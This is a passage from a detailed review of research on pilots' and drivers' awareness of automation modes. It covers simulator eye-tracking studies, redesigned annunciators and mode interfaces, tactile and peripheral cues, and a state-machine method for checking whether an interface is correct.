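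A NASA experiment in 2016 produced the same ambiguity in a more urgent situation. *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State*, by Dill, Young and colleagues, describes how 11 crews responded when a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, failed at about 1,600 feet. The failure caused the automation to hold the engines at idle, and the annunciator changed to IDLE and ROLLOUT FLARE, modes meant for the landing itself. Eight of the 11 pilots flying looked at the annunciator within five seconds, but on five flights the pilot monitoring took more than 18 seconds to look at it.

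Several crews nonetheless waited 30 to 60 seconds before disconnecting the automation. Some never mentioned the new labels, although eye tracking showed that they had looked at or near them. They asked things like "why is it doing that?", which is nearly identical to a question Wiener had heard from pilots decades earlier. None of the 22 pilots had encountered this failure before, so even those who read the labels may not have known how to interpret them.

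The remedy depends on which failure has occurred. If pilots aren't looking, a designer can move the information closer to where they do look, or make changes conspicuous enough to draw their attention. If they look but miss a change, it would help to mark what has changed and keep the mark until they have had time to notice it, so that detection doesn't depend on memory. These remedies are little use to a pilot who reads VNAV ALT correctly but expects the aircraft to descend. That pilot needs a display that shows what the aircraft will do, a simpler set of modes, or better training.

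In practice, failures to notice and failures to understand are hard to separate because understanding also guides where people look. In *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary describe monitoring as sense-making, in which pilots form an expectation and look for evidence about it. They found no research that had identified a meaningful scanning pattern for the whole cockpit. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues offer some support for the sense-making account in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*. They gave 19 first officers a series of problems, such as an altitude restriction that the aircraft was about to miss. The pilots who succeeded appeared to shift their gaze to whichever display mattered for the problem, while the others showed no clear shift. Some pilots may therefore not look at a label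 because they don't know that it is about to matter.

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with evidence of what pilots say, know and do to find out where a pilot's awareness broke down. They suggest that a correct action may be the best single measure, since a pilot who acts correctly has probably noticed and understood the mode. But one of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study would have disconnected the autothrottle without knowing why it was necessary.

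### The limits of small simulator studies

Most of these experiments had between 10 and 40 pilots, so the percentages are imprecise. A result of 16 out of 20 is statistically compatible with a true share of about 56% to 94%, assuming a random sample of pilots, but Sarter and Woods's pilots were volunteers.

The experiments also cannot show how often pilots miss modes in ordinary service. Researchers packed an hour with events a pilot might not meet in years, and sometimes removed help a real cockpit would provide. In the 2016 NASA experiment, they disconnected the autothrottle and silenced its warning tone, and on one flight the speed fell by more than 80 knots before the pilot monitoring spoke up. In several studies, an instructor or a member of the research team sat in the other seat, so the results are weak evidence of how often a normal crew would have caught the mistake. On the other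 hand, pilots in a simulator know someone is watching them and may be more alert than usual.

Missing a label is also not necessarily dangerous, since most mode changes are routine. These experiments give good reason to doubt that displaying a label ensures that pilots understand it. But none of them compared the standard annunciator with an alternative, so they do not establish that the same pilots would have done better with a different display.

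## What should a display say about present and coming modes?

A conventional mode label usually describes how the autopilot is controlling the aircraft, for instance with pitch or thrust, and pilots have to work out what the aircraft will do. Since the 1990s, researchers and manufacturers have designed displays that show this more directly. Some rename the modes, some show them graphically, and others put mode information closer to where pilots look. The evidence for these designs is uneven, and one of the most ambitious was never tested with airline pilots as planned.

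### Two descents with the same labels

Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, redesigned the annunciator of the MD-11, an airliner whose flight computer plans an efficient descent path. If air traffic control keeps the aircraft at altitude past the start of that path, the aircraft ends up above it. Once the crew can descend, the autopilot gets the aircraft back to the path quickly by setting the engines to idle and lowering the nose until the aircraft is flying about 10 knots below its maximum speed.

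A different problem arises when the computer plans a path so steep that following it would make the aircraft go too fast. The autopilot then leaves the path and holds a steady, slower speed. The path becomes shallower at lower altitudes, and the aircraft eventually meets it again.

In the first case, the pilot should expect the speed to rise and should check whether the aircraft can still meet the next altitude restriction. In the second, the autopilot has changed its behaviour without a command. Yet the MD-11 displayed PITCH and IDLE in both cases, because pitch was controlling speed while the engines idled. Only the speed target differed, at 355 knots in one example and 340 in the other.

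The new annunciator kept the speed and altitude targets but replaced the two control labels with one name for the aircraft's behaviour. It showed LATE DESCENT in the first case and DESCENT OVERSPEED in the second. Eight such names covered normal operations.

Feary and colleagues tested the names with 27 MD-11 pilots on a simulated flight from Portland to Seattle. One group used the standard display. A second group used the same display after taking a computer course of up to two hours on how the aircraft manages climbs and descents. A third group took the course and used the new names. The researchers stopped the simulator at eight points to ask the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what would come next.

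| Average score | Standard display | Course only | Course and new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next labels | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Describing the current situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Describing the next situation | 79% | 77% | 83% |

The researchers considered the label predictions their most important result, but pilots with the new display predicted one behaviour name while the others predicted two control modes. The scoring counted the name twice to make the totals comparable. For the other two rows, everyone answered the same questions, and the new names helped more with describing the present than with predicting what came next. The displays stayed on during the questions, so pilots could read the new names while describing the current situation. Labels are meant to be used this way, but it means the result tests reading as well as understanding.

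Greater experience in the MD-11 does not explain the advantage, since the pilots with the new names averaged 604 hours in it, compared with 1,672 for those with the standard display. But everyone who used the new names had also taken the course, so the experiment doesn't show whether the names would help pilots who hadn't. Most pilots liked the new strip, though some were uncomfortable about losing the pitch and thrust labels.

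### Drawing the modes

Edwin Hutchins went further and replaced the text with pictures. In his 1996 report to NASA, *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, he argued that the form of information may matter more than the amount. He had become a commercial pilot and had spent more than 300 hours observing airline crews from the cockpit jumpseat.

He observed five Boeing 757 departures from San Diego, and on three of them the crew was surprised when the aircraft levelled off at 8,000 feet. In the two cases he describes, the controller had cleared the aircraft to climb higher and the crew had set the higher altitude, but the flight computer still contained a restriction. The restriction appeared as text on a page that the crew might not have had open.

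Hutchins also found a simple rule relating the pitch and autothrottle modes of the Boeing 747-400. The aircraft had 7 roll modes, 9 pitch modes and 5 autothrottle modes, which gives 315 combinations, although only about 60 occur. In almost all of these, the autothrottle sets thrust when pitch controls speed, and controls speed when pitch controls the vertical path. The cockpit did not show this relationship. One first officer pressed the speed button five times with no effect because the mode he was in already controlled speed.

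Hutchins's interface makes the rule visible. It has a speed scale on the left, an altitude scale on the right and a side view of the flight path between them. A small aeroplane icon stands for pitch and a small engine icon for thrust. The aeroplane is next to the speed scale when pitch is controlling speed and next to the altitude scale when pitch is controlling the path. An icon sits between the scales if the flight computer set its target and outside them if the pilot did. Engaged modes are green, armed modes are white, and modes the pilot could select have a blue outline. Unavailable modes do not appear.

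In the side view, a magenta line shows the computer's planned path and a green line shows the altitude where the aircraft will level off. Altitude restrictions look like goalposts and turn amber if the aircraft is likely to miss them. This display would have shown the San Diego crews the 8,000-foot restriction as goalposts on their route.

In Hutchins's design, pilots also select modes on the same picture. To engage the heading mode, the pilot touches the heading marker on the map, and so has to see where it points first. In an ordinary cockpit, pressing the heading button turns the aircraft toward whatever heading the selector holds, which may be behind the aircraft.

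He checked that the interface could represent all 102 autoflight actions and display changes in a simulated flight, and his team installed a prototype in a NASA simulator. They planned to compare it with the standard cockpit using 747-400 pilots, but the simulators went out of service in the fall of 1995 and the grant ended before they were back in use. He expected the display to reduce errors, but this is a prediction. He conceded that the display looked busy and that pilots might struggle to touch the right icon in turbulence.

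Other evidence supports at least the side view. In a separate simulator experiment from the same period, airline pilots used a display of the aircraft's vertical path in scenarios based on known mode problems. They did significantly better in some scenarios, but the display made no measurable difference where another instrument already showed the relevant information explicitly. A picture therefore seems to help most when it shows information that the other instruments don't make explicit.

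Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics It Ought to Be in Pictures* (2000) describes a simpler proposal by the designer Walmsley, in which small pictures of the aircraft's manoeuvre change colour with the level of automation. Blue means manual flight, green means ordinary autopilot use, and magenta means higher-level automation, such as a flight computer managing the vertical path, which Walmsley called "doing sneaky things".

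### One mode change on three displays

When an aircraft descends on a computed path that is too steep, its speed builds up. Near the speed limit, the autopilot stops following the path and controls the speed instead. On a Boeing, the mode changes from VNAV PTH to VNAV SPD, and Hutchins listed this among the changes that come without warning.

| Moment | Boeing text labels | Hutchins's icons | Feary and colleagues' names |
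|---|---|---|---|
| Following the path | VNAV PTH | Green aeroplane beside the altitude scale | DESCENT |
| Speed nears the limit | VNAV PTH | The aeroplane turns amber | DESCENT |
| After the change | VNAV SPD, in a box at first | The aeroplane is beside the speed scale | DESCENT OVERSPEED |

The text labels change by three letters, and a pilot who notices still has to know that SPD means the aircraft is no longer holding its path and may arrive too high at the next restriction. DESCENT OVERSPEED needs less interpretation because it names the reason for the change, but it appears only afterwards.

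Hutchins's aeroplane icon turns amber beforehand, while the crew can still slow down, for example with the speed brakes. The side view would then show the aircraft leaving its path, with an amber goalpost if a restriction were at risk. But pilots have to learn what the icons mean, whereas they already know the word "overspeed".

### Putting the information where pilots look

Before their experiment, Feary and colleagues surveyed 203 MD-11 pilots about which displays they used to follow the automation. Only 59% said they always or usually used the annunciator, compared with 94% for the altitude scale and 98% for the speed scale. Pilots may overstate such habits, but the ranking fits the eye-tracking results.

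One remedy is to move the mode labels beside the controls. Pilots select most modes on a panel at the glareshield, the ledge above the main instruments, and then have to look down at the annunciator to confirm the result. In *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes*, Li, White and colleagues (2016) tested the new position in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their 19 participants, who included professional and private pilots and aerospace engineers, spent less time on each glance at the labels than they did with the labels in the usual position. Their pupils were also smaller, which the researchers took as a sign of lower workload.

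Another design leaves the labels in place and adds a green border around each value that the automation is controlling. To find out whether the automation is controlling airspeed on a conventional Boeing 777 display, a pilot first has to read the autothrottle label. If it is SPD, the autothrottle is controlling airspeed. If it is THR or HOLD, the pilot has to check whether the pitch label shows a mode that controls speed, and then whether the autopilot is on. With the new display, the pilot only has to see whether there is a border around the airspeed, which pilots look at constantly anyway.

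In a simulator test of the border, 12 pilots and 8 aerospace engineers called out changes in speed, altitude and mode labels during five scenarios. With the border, they looked at the display for shorter periods at a time and rated their workload lower than with the standard version. Pupil size did not differ significantly. The engineers adapted to the border better than the pilots, probably because the pilots had years of practice with the standard version.

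Shorter glances suggest that information is easier to take in, but they do not measure how many changes people catch. Participants in the border experiment also only had to notice that a label had changed, not explain what it meant. A border shows the pilot that the automation is controlling the speed now, but not when it will stop doing so.

### Fewer modes and a preview

Boeing researchers eventually concluded that the modes themselves needed redesigning. Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw reported in a 2004 paper, quoted in Rosenkrans's *Autoflight Audit* (2008), that a typical airliner had about 25 modes. Pilots missed 30 to 40% of label changes even though a green box highlighted each one. Some also wrongly believed that every vertical navigation mode took its altitude target from the flight plan.

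The new interface has only seven modes, which cover everything from taxiing to landing. Labels such as CLIMB and LEFT TURN describe the flight path. The display shows whether the aircraft is following targets from the flight computer or from the control panel, and a "preview line" shows new control-panel targets as the pilot enters them.

Knowing the source of a target matters because the cockpit may contain several conflicting targets. Hutchins saw a crew set 35,000 feet on the control panel, as the controller had instructed, and then begin to level off at 31,000 because that was the cruising altitude in the flight computer. Both numbers were available in the cockpit, but the crew had no obvious sign of which one the autopilot would follow.

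Honeywell pursued a similar idea. According to the journalist Guy Norris, the company demonstrated a system built around actions and targets, in which pilots could enter a controller's instructions directly. Honeywell blamed the functionality of existing systems more than their interface. That matters for display design because a short label like CLIMB can be accurate only if the aircraft climbs in much the same way each time the label appears.

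Boeing's team published an experimental evaluation of its interface in 2006. Looking back over the field, Mumaw (2021) wrote in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* that a handful of redesigns had removed or reduced confusion and errors. He helped create one of them, so his assessment is not neutral. It is also hard to tell which part of a complete redesign made the difference, because the names, the number of modes and the preview all change together.

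### An interpreter for existing cockpits

Mumaw's "Plan B" is for aircraft that will keep their existing automation. It adds a separate display that interprets the existing system and shows, in simple graphics, what the automation is doing now and will do next. Airlines could retrofit the display without removing the annunciator.

NASA has studied similar displays. In *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations* (2020), Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, including Mumaw, had pilots try one called "Automation Does What?" in a simulator and compared it with a cockpit modelled on the Boeing 787. Another NASA project, *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State*, tested a system that calculates the aircraft's path for the next five minutes from the automation's current and intended state. Its rationale was that many triggers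 for a mode change are hidden or scattered among displays, so a pilot has to combine them to work out whether and when the change will happen.

An interpreter has two weaknesses that a full redesign could avoid. Hutchins counted at least ten "languages" for describing the flight path in a 1990s cockpit, including those of the control panel, the labels, the charts and the controller's speech. An interpreter adds another, even if it is easier to understand. It also has to predict correctly what the automation will do, and the MD-11's vertical guidance software alone had 289 rules for selecting targets and control modes. A confident but wrong prediction might be worse than no prediction.

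### What the redesigns have in common

All of these designs reduce the reasoning a pilot must do between reading a display and knowing what the aircraft will do. The most direct way is to show the aircraft's behaviour. This principle also has the best experimental support, because Feary and colleagues changed the names while giving two of their groups the same training.

Showing a target together with its source addresses a different mistake, in which a pilot knows that the aircraft is climbing but is wrong about where it will stop. Hutchins used position to indicate the source, and Boeing's interface distinguishes the two sources explicitly, but no experiment described here isolated the effect.

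Announcing the next change is more useful if the display also shows its trigger. Hutchins's aeroplane icon turns amber as the speed approaches its limit, so the pilot can see that a change is coming and the reason for it. That helps with Wiener's "why" question, which is much harder to answer after the event. This part of the design most needed testing in the cancelled experiment, because pilots can miss an amber icon as easily as a new label.

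Pilots are more likely to notice mode information if it is beside the speed and altitude, where they already look. Designers can add only a few items there before the speed and altitude become harder to read, so they may have to convey the rest through senses other than sight.

Outside aviation, a 2025 paper on joint activity design, which concerns machines that share work with people, includes a related heuristic on the clarity of modes. The cockpit work suggests that a display has to make clear more than which mode is active, because the pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did not descend could read the label.

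### Why airliners kept the text labels

In the 1990s, FlightGlobal reported that manufacturers would build many thousands more airliners with basically the same cockpits over the next 15 years or so. Victor Riley of Honeywell wanted "revolutionary, rather than evolutionary" improvement. In 2021, Mumaw wrote that the interfaces of the newest jets had still changed little.

His explanation is economic. Pilots need a type rating, a qualification for a particular kind of aircraft, and manufacturers try to keep new versions similar enough to share one, so that airlines can move pilots between old and new aircraft with little extra training. A new mode interface could require more training or even a separate rating. Regulators may also take longer to approve an unfamiliar design or may demand changes late in development. The manufacturer would bear these costs early and with certainty, whereas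 the benefit would be a reduction in already rare events.

Keeping displays similar across a fleet also has some safety value. A pilot who flies two versions of an aircraft in the same week could confuse their modes, so an improved display might cause new errors until the whole fleet had it. This risk is a stronger reason to change displays gradually than to leave them as they are.

Regulators have known about mode confusion for decades. It received much more attention after conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot contributed to the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. In June 1996, a human factors team at the FAA (1996) published a report on the interfaces between crews and modern cockpits, after discussions with manufacturers and airlines. The team "frequently heard about automation 'surprises'" (quoted in *Understanding Autoflight*) and listed pilots' understanding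 of modes among the issues.

Ten years later, the FAA changed its rule on autopilots and related systems for the first time since 1964. In proposing the change, it called pilots' lack of awareness of modes and transitions "a significant safety vulnerability". In the new standards, the FAA requires the mode indications described earlier and asks manufacturers to consider how past designs caused confusion. Those designs include speed and heading knobs that feel alike, a single switch that sets several kinds of target, and a control panel whose layout does not match the order of the labels.

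A strip of text can meet these standards, which require manufacturers to indicate the mode clearly but not to show what the aircraft will do in that mode. A company with an approved annunciator therefore has little regulatory reason to replace it.

Officials and manufacturers could reply that they had made progress by other means. Nicholas Sabatini, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told Lacagnina (2006) that there had been "significant improvements since the 1996 study", but said more were necessary. A government and industry group updating the 1996 recommendations also saw progress, which it credited to better design, training and operating practice, but found that incident reports still described crews having trouble with the automation.

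Some airlines adopted blunt solutions. Hutchins reported that Southwest had put metal covers over two navigation mode buttons on its 737s to stop crews using them, and that United did not teach the vertical navigation modes at its training centre. The head of Airbus's training subsidiary said that its A320 course deliberately left out some combinations of modes. Boeing's Mode Awareness Program, which Mumaw presented in 2000, made recommendations for training, the interface and the underlying functions. For aircraft already in service, training was the easiest of these to change.

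Boeing now wants "explainable automation", in which pilots can trace, understand and override every automated action, according to a trade article reprinted in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *Boeing's new cockpit design*. So far this is a design philosophy without test results. Boeing's change in approach follows two crashes of the 737 MAX involving MCAS, a flight-control function that had no dedicated display and gave no indication when it activated. JDA, a consultancy, sees a risk in Boeing's plan to combine data from several sensors into a single recommendation, because pilots may lose sight of the separate readings they would compare to check it.

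## Can sound, touch and peripheral vision convey mode changes better?

Pilots and drivers usually learn of a mode change by reading something, and they can read only one thing at a time. A pilot studying a chart when a mode label changes will miss the change, however clear the wording. A sound or vibration can still alert that pilot, and a flash at the edge of vision can too, to some extent.

### Why another sense might help

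The idea that sound, touch and peripheral vision could convey mode changes better rests on Wickens's multiple-resource theory. It holds that people have several partly separate supplies of attention, so two tasks interfere less when they use different senses. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite two meta-analyses that support the theory. In one, adding touch to a visual display improved performance, especially under high workload. In the other, tactile requests to take over worked better than visual ones when drivers were doing visually demanding tasks.

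Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* adopts three requirements for a cue of this kind. People should be able to notice it while doing other work, get some idea from it of what has happened, and judge it without looking straight at it. They can then decide whether to look now or finish what they are doing.

Peripheral vision meets the first requirement fairly well, because it is good at detecting movement and changes in brightness. It narrows under stress, though apparently less in people who are used to dividing their attention among displays, as pilots are. When Sarter was writing, cockpits hardly used touch, apart from warnings such as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when a stall is near. Manufacturers had removed some of the few tactile and peripheral cues in older cockpits without thoroughly studying the effects.

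However, a signal sent through a different sense may not get a quick response. Sarter cites an experiment by Latorella in which people took longer to start an interrupting task when it arrived through a different sense from the one they were already using.

### A vibration at the wrist

In an experiment published in 1999, Aaron Sklar and Sarter had 21 flight instructors fly a desktop simulator of a modern airliner while detecting other traffic and mode changes they had not commanded. One group had the usual annunciator, another had only a small vibrating device on the wrist, and the third had both. A vibration on the inner wrist meant a change of autothrottle mode, and one on the outer wrist a change of roll mode.

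The pilots with only the annunciator noticed 83% of the changes, while both groups with vibration noticed nearly all of them, according to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000). The vibration groups also responded faster, usually by only about a second, though in one case they took about two seconds instead of five. The detection rate probably matters more, since a pilot who misses a change may not find out about it for a long time. Vibration helped most when the pilots were busy managing the automation, and it did not make them worse at holding their flight path or spotting traffic.

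Mark Nikolic and Sarter tested peripheral visual cues in a similar experiment, published in 2001. Some pilots had a more conspicuous annunciator, and others had a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. The colour of the cue showed which kind of mode had changed. Both cues helped pilots detect more mode changes without harming their other tasks, but the pilots still missed a considerable number. A follow-up study suggested that this was because people easily miss a flash among moving things of similar colours, which modern cockpit displays usually contain.

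Pilots rarely mistook one kind of change for the other. They were less likely to miss a change signalled by vibration than one signalled by the peripheral cues, but slightly more likely to misidentify it. Sarter counted seven misidentifications among 168 changes with vibration and one among 576 with the peripheral cues.

Pilots also sometimes failed to feel the device when they were using that arm, for instance to move the controls, and the vibration of a real aircraft might mask it. Detecting mode changes was part of their assigned task, which may explain why even the annunciator group caught 83%, while the airline pilots flying from Amsterdam to London never checked 40% of theirs. Pilots who aren't watching for changes have more to gain from a cue they can feel, but they also haven't been asked to respond to it, so the size of the benefit in ordinary service is hard to predict.

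### Little testing outside the simulator

In *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021) found 1,051 papers published since 2011 and judged 103 relevant enough to analyse. They counted 23 that dealt with feedback through more than one sense. Most of the experiments took place in simulators or laboratories, and they found only one long-term study of everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

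The reviewers found mixed results. Pilots tended to reject sound as a main source of mode information, and designers reserved it for critical situations because cockpits are noisy. Vibration could become annoying. In one driving study, feedback through the steering wheel made drivers' responses worse, and in another, a sound combined with a dashboard symbol was not enough to convey the mode. Car researchers had also tried scent. The reviewers concluded that existing displays were often too simple for the automation they described, but that adding a cue could overload people whichever sense it used.

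### Warning drivers before the automation stops

In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) tested a richer design with 40 drivers over three weeks. Their simulated car steered itself and kept its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver had to supervise it. In sharp bends or where the lane markings had worn away, the car suspended automatic steering but kept the cruise control running, so the driver had to know to take over only the steering.

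One group had a basic dashboard that showed which functions were on. The other group's dashboard also had a cloud symbol that grew and turned from yellow to red as the automation neared a limit, with a short message about the cause and what to do. Two descending notes meant the driver now had to steer, and three meant the driver had to control speed as well. The steering wheel was stiffer while the car was steering, and it jerked three times when the automation stopped steering.

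The table shows where the second group did measurably better than the first.

| Situation | Looked at the dashboard more beforehand | Knew more about the limit | Drove better afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worn lane markings | Yes | No | No |
| Slow traffic | No | Yes | No |
| Fog | No | No | Yes |

In fog, the drivers with the extra cues stayed about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. They looked at the dashboard no more than the others did, so Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that they saw the size and colour of the cloud in their peripheral vision. But the sounds or the jerks could equally explain the result, because the experiment introduced all the cues together.

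The gains in knowledge were also narrow. Drivers with the extra cues were more aware that the automation had limits in bends and in slow traffic, but they were no better at saying which function would stop, even though the car played a different tune for each case. In slow traffic, they leaned toward the wrong answer that the cruise control could brake for any vehicle ahead, with an average score below 4 out of 10.

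Their trust in the automation nevertheless rose by a median of one point on a ten-point scale, while the other group's median did not change. Monsaingeon and colleagues count this as a benefit, but that is doubtful because these drivers still overestimated the cruise control and handled most of the suspensions no better than the other group. The richer interface also took more effort to use, with a workload rating of 21.6 out of 60 compared with 16.2, though both are low.

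Timing may have been part of the problem, because the notes played only when the automation reached its limit. In an earlier experiment by Seppelt and Lee, a continuous sound helped drivers keep a safer margin when they had to brake hard. Such a sound is closer to the continual, unobtrusive commentary that Norman wanted.

### Feeling what the automation is doing

Touch can also provide continuous information. People who steer something know what command they are giving before they see its effect, whereas a supervisor sees only the effect. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) therefore propose letting the supervisor feel the automation's command through a control that moves under the hand.

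The advantage can be put mathematically. Suppose an operator is steering a cursor toward a moving target. In a simplified model that ignores reaction time, the command *u* is proportional to the distance between the target's position *r* and the cursor's position *y*:

u = K(r − y)

The cursor moves at a speed set by *u*, so it always lags behind the target. A supervisor who sees only the cursor has to use *y* as a guess at where the target is. One who also knows *u* can rearrange the equation and work out the target's position before the cursor gets there:

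r = y + u/K

In a simulation that included a reaction delay, this reduced the average error of the guess by about 30%.

Ten participants then watched a cursor follow one of three moving targets and pressed a key to show which one. A human operator with a joystick stood in for the automation. In one condition, the participants rested a hand on a second joystick that moved with the operator's. In another, they only watched it move, and in the third it stayed still.

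| Operator's command | Time with the correct target selected | Average delay after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| Seen | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| Felt | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

Accuracy was higher when participants felt the command than when they saw it, and this was the only statistically significant difference between any two conditions. The experiment therefore does not establish that feeling the command is better than having no access to it. Participants said they either ignored the visible joystick or found it distracting, which fits the idea that two visual sources compete for attention.

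If the benefit is real, it differs from that of a wrist vibration because the supervisor learns the automation's goal. The captain of the China Airlines 747 would have had this sort of information if his hands had been on the control wheel. But this works only when the goal affects the automation's movements. An aircraft in level cruise, for example, would feel the same in VNAV ALT as in VNAV PTH.

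### Feeling aware and being aware

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 18 people supervised a simulated autonomous car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They followed events on screens, through a vest with 40 vibrating points that indicated where each vehicle was coming from, or both. The screens were off when they used the vest alone.

| Average awareness score | Screens | Vest | Both |
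|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Participants scored significantly higher overall in both vest conditions than with the screens alone, and they did not report a higher workload. If the scores are taken at face value, people were more aware of their surroundings when they could not see them than when they could.

The way the researchers measured awareness may explain this. They used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which adds people's ratings of their own understanding and available attention, then subtracts their rating of the situation's demands. A display that makes a situation feel simpler can therefore raise the score even if the person knows less about it. Someone with blank screens cannot see what the vest leaves out, so they have little reason to feel unaware. On understanding alone, people's ratings were not significantly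 higher with the vest than with the screens.

The main alternative is to stop the simulation and ask questions that have right answers, much as Feary and colleagues did with their MD-11 pilots. Wang and colleagues considered this impractical for such short trials. They cite a 1998 comparison in which answers to such questions reflected what people knew, while SART was more closely related to their confidence. Wang and colleagues' participants also reported aloud how many vehicles had converged, from where and in what order, but the published results include an analysis of the ratings and not of the accuracy of these reports.

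The distinction matters especially for mode awareness, because people who make mode errors generally think they know the mode. A pilot who is wrongly sure that the aircraft is about to descend will still rate their awareness highly. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found that researchers had no direct measure of mode awareness and often used general questionnaires such as SART instead. Wang's experiment also provides only indirect evidence about modes. It concerned approaching hazards, and the vest gave people the information they had to report.

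### How much a vibration can convey

People can detect almost every touch but still be poor at telling one from another. Gilliland and Schlegel (1994), in *Tactile Stimulation of the Human Head for Information Display*, found that people noticed every light tap on the head. They identified the correct location 93% of the time with six possible locations, but only 47% with twelve. The 747-400 has 21 roll, pitch and autothrottle modes, far more than a pilot could reliably tell apart by location alone. More elaborate patterns don't easily solve this problem. Wang and colleagues tried sweeping vibrations in preliminary tests, but these confused people when several hazards arrived together, so the researchers settled on simple dots.

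A vibration is more useful as a prompt to look at the annunciator than as a replacement for it, because the annunciator's label can show the name of the new mode and remains after the vibration stops. The prompt would help a pilot who was looking elsewhere, but not one who misunderstands the label.

The advantage may also shrink with use. In Sklar and Sarter's experiment, the wrist device was new to participants and had a single purpose. If it became common, designers of other cockpit systems would want to use it too, and people tend to respond less to alerts that seldom require action. Sarter adds that people detect a cue more readily in the sense where they expect it and less readily in others, and that frequent cues in one sense build up that expectation. Frequent vibrations might therefore make pilots slower to notice a light or a sound. None of these experiments lasted long enough to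 show how pilots would respond after months of daily use.

Designers could limit vibrations by signalling only the changes that the pilot did not command. On the Amsterdam–London flights, that would have meant signalling 171 changes instead of 418. But it is not always obvious which changes a pilot has commanded. At Bangalore, the aircraft went into OPEN DESCENT because a pilot selected a lower altitude at the wrong moment, so a device that ignored every change triggered by a pilot's input would not have vibrated.

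## How much of a complex configuration must be shown?

A pilot can tell only a handful of vibrations apart but can read dozens of text labels. How many distinctions the pilot needs is a separate question. Nobody could read a display of every setting while flying. A display of fewer settings is easier to read, but it may look the same in two conditions in which the aircraft will behave differently.

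### Counting the combinations

Take the roughly 25 modes that Boeing counted on a typical airliner, and suppose, for illustration, that 5 of them control thrust, 8 the lateral path and 12 the vertical path. One of each kind is active at any moment, so the number of combinations is

5 × 8 × 12 = 480

Armed modes multiply the number of combinations. If the crew could also arm one of three lateral modes or none, and one of three vertical modes or none, the 480 combinations would become 480 × 4 × 4 = 7,680. Each of these can occur with hundreds of different target speeds, altitudes and headings.

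The Airbus type that Walmsley described to Aviation Today had 11 autothrust modes, 17 vertical modes and 10 lateral modes. That makes 1,870 combinations, not counting three further landing modes that combine several functions.

These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because most combinations may never occur, as Hutchins found on the 747-400. An annunciator with a column for each kind of mode also needs only 25 labels to show all 480 combinations in the example. The labels don't show how one combination leads to another. Vakil and Hansman (2000) suggested in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft* that the way aircraft pass between modes may have contributed to several incidents and accidents.

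Crews also have to keep track of much more than modes. Sarter's *Information Management on the Flight Deck of Highly Automated Aircraft* (2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, compares the Boeing 737-500, which entered service in 1990, with the 787, which followed in 2011. Sarter worked with an airline pilot who had flown and taught on both, and they had about 7,500 pages of manuals to draw on. The 787's main flight display has everything on its 737 counterpart, plus altitude and vertical speed, which the 737 shows on separate dials. It also shows how accurately the aircraft is navigating and what kind of automatic landing it can make. A small map and a block of flight data surround it. The 787 also lacks some of the 737's controls, such as the switches for heating the airspeed probes, which it heats automatically.

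Sarter concluded that pilots had more information, but that the new flexibility in how it was displayed affected them just as much. On the 787, pilots can move whole displays from one screen to another, so they may have to search for information that was always in the same place on the 737. Her comparison of two Airbus models was incomplete because she lacked formal documentation. She also relied partly on interviews and found little empirical data on how these changes affect performance, so her study is good evidence that pilots have more to look at, but not that they understand less.

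### Comparing the machine with the user's picture of it

Designers who want to leave information out need a way to check that they haven't left out too much. Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, and Asaf Degani, then at NASA, developed one. *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* covers the information that an interface provides, including manuals and training, but not its graphics. Heymann and Degani say an interface should be correct, meaning that it gives users enough information to do their tasks, and succinct.

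The method starts with a *state machine*, which is a list of the states a system can be in and a rule for what each event does in each state. Event *a* moves the machine from state *q* to state δ(*q*, *a*). The user's simplified picture is a second, smaller state machine, in which the same event leads from state *p* to state η(*p*, *a*).

The analyst starts both machines together, works through every possible sequence of events, and records each resulting pair of states (*q*, *p*). The task determines which differences between states matter. Let *g*(*q*) be the fact about the machine that the user needs to know, such as whether the cruise control is holding the car's speed, and let *h*(*p*) be that fact according to the user's picture of the machine. The analyst looks for three faults.

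| Fault | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Error state | The picture is wrong about something the user needs to know | *g*(*q*) ≠ *h*(*p*) |
| Blocking state | The user can cause a change that is missing from the picture | δ(*q*, *a*) exists but η(*p*, *a*) does not |
| Augmenting state | The picture includes a change that the machine cannot make | η(*p*, *a*) exists but δ(*q*, *a*) does not |

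A pilot who believes the aircraft is in VNAV PTH when it is in VNAV ALT is in an error state. Sarter and Woods's study of 737 pilots provides examples of the other two states. Pilots who knew no way to leave approach mode had a blocking state in their mental model, and those who wrongly expected a second press of the approach button to exit the mode had an augmenting state.

If none of these faults occurs in any pair of states the two machines can reach, the picture is correct for the task, however much detail it omits.

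### One light for two conditions

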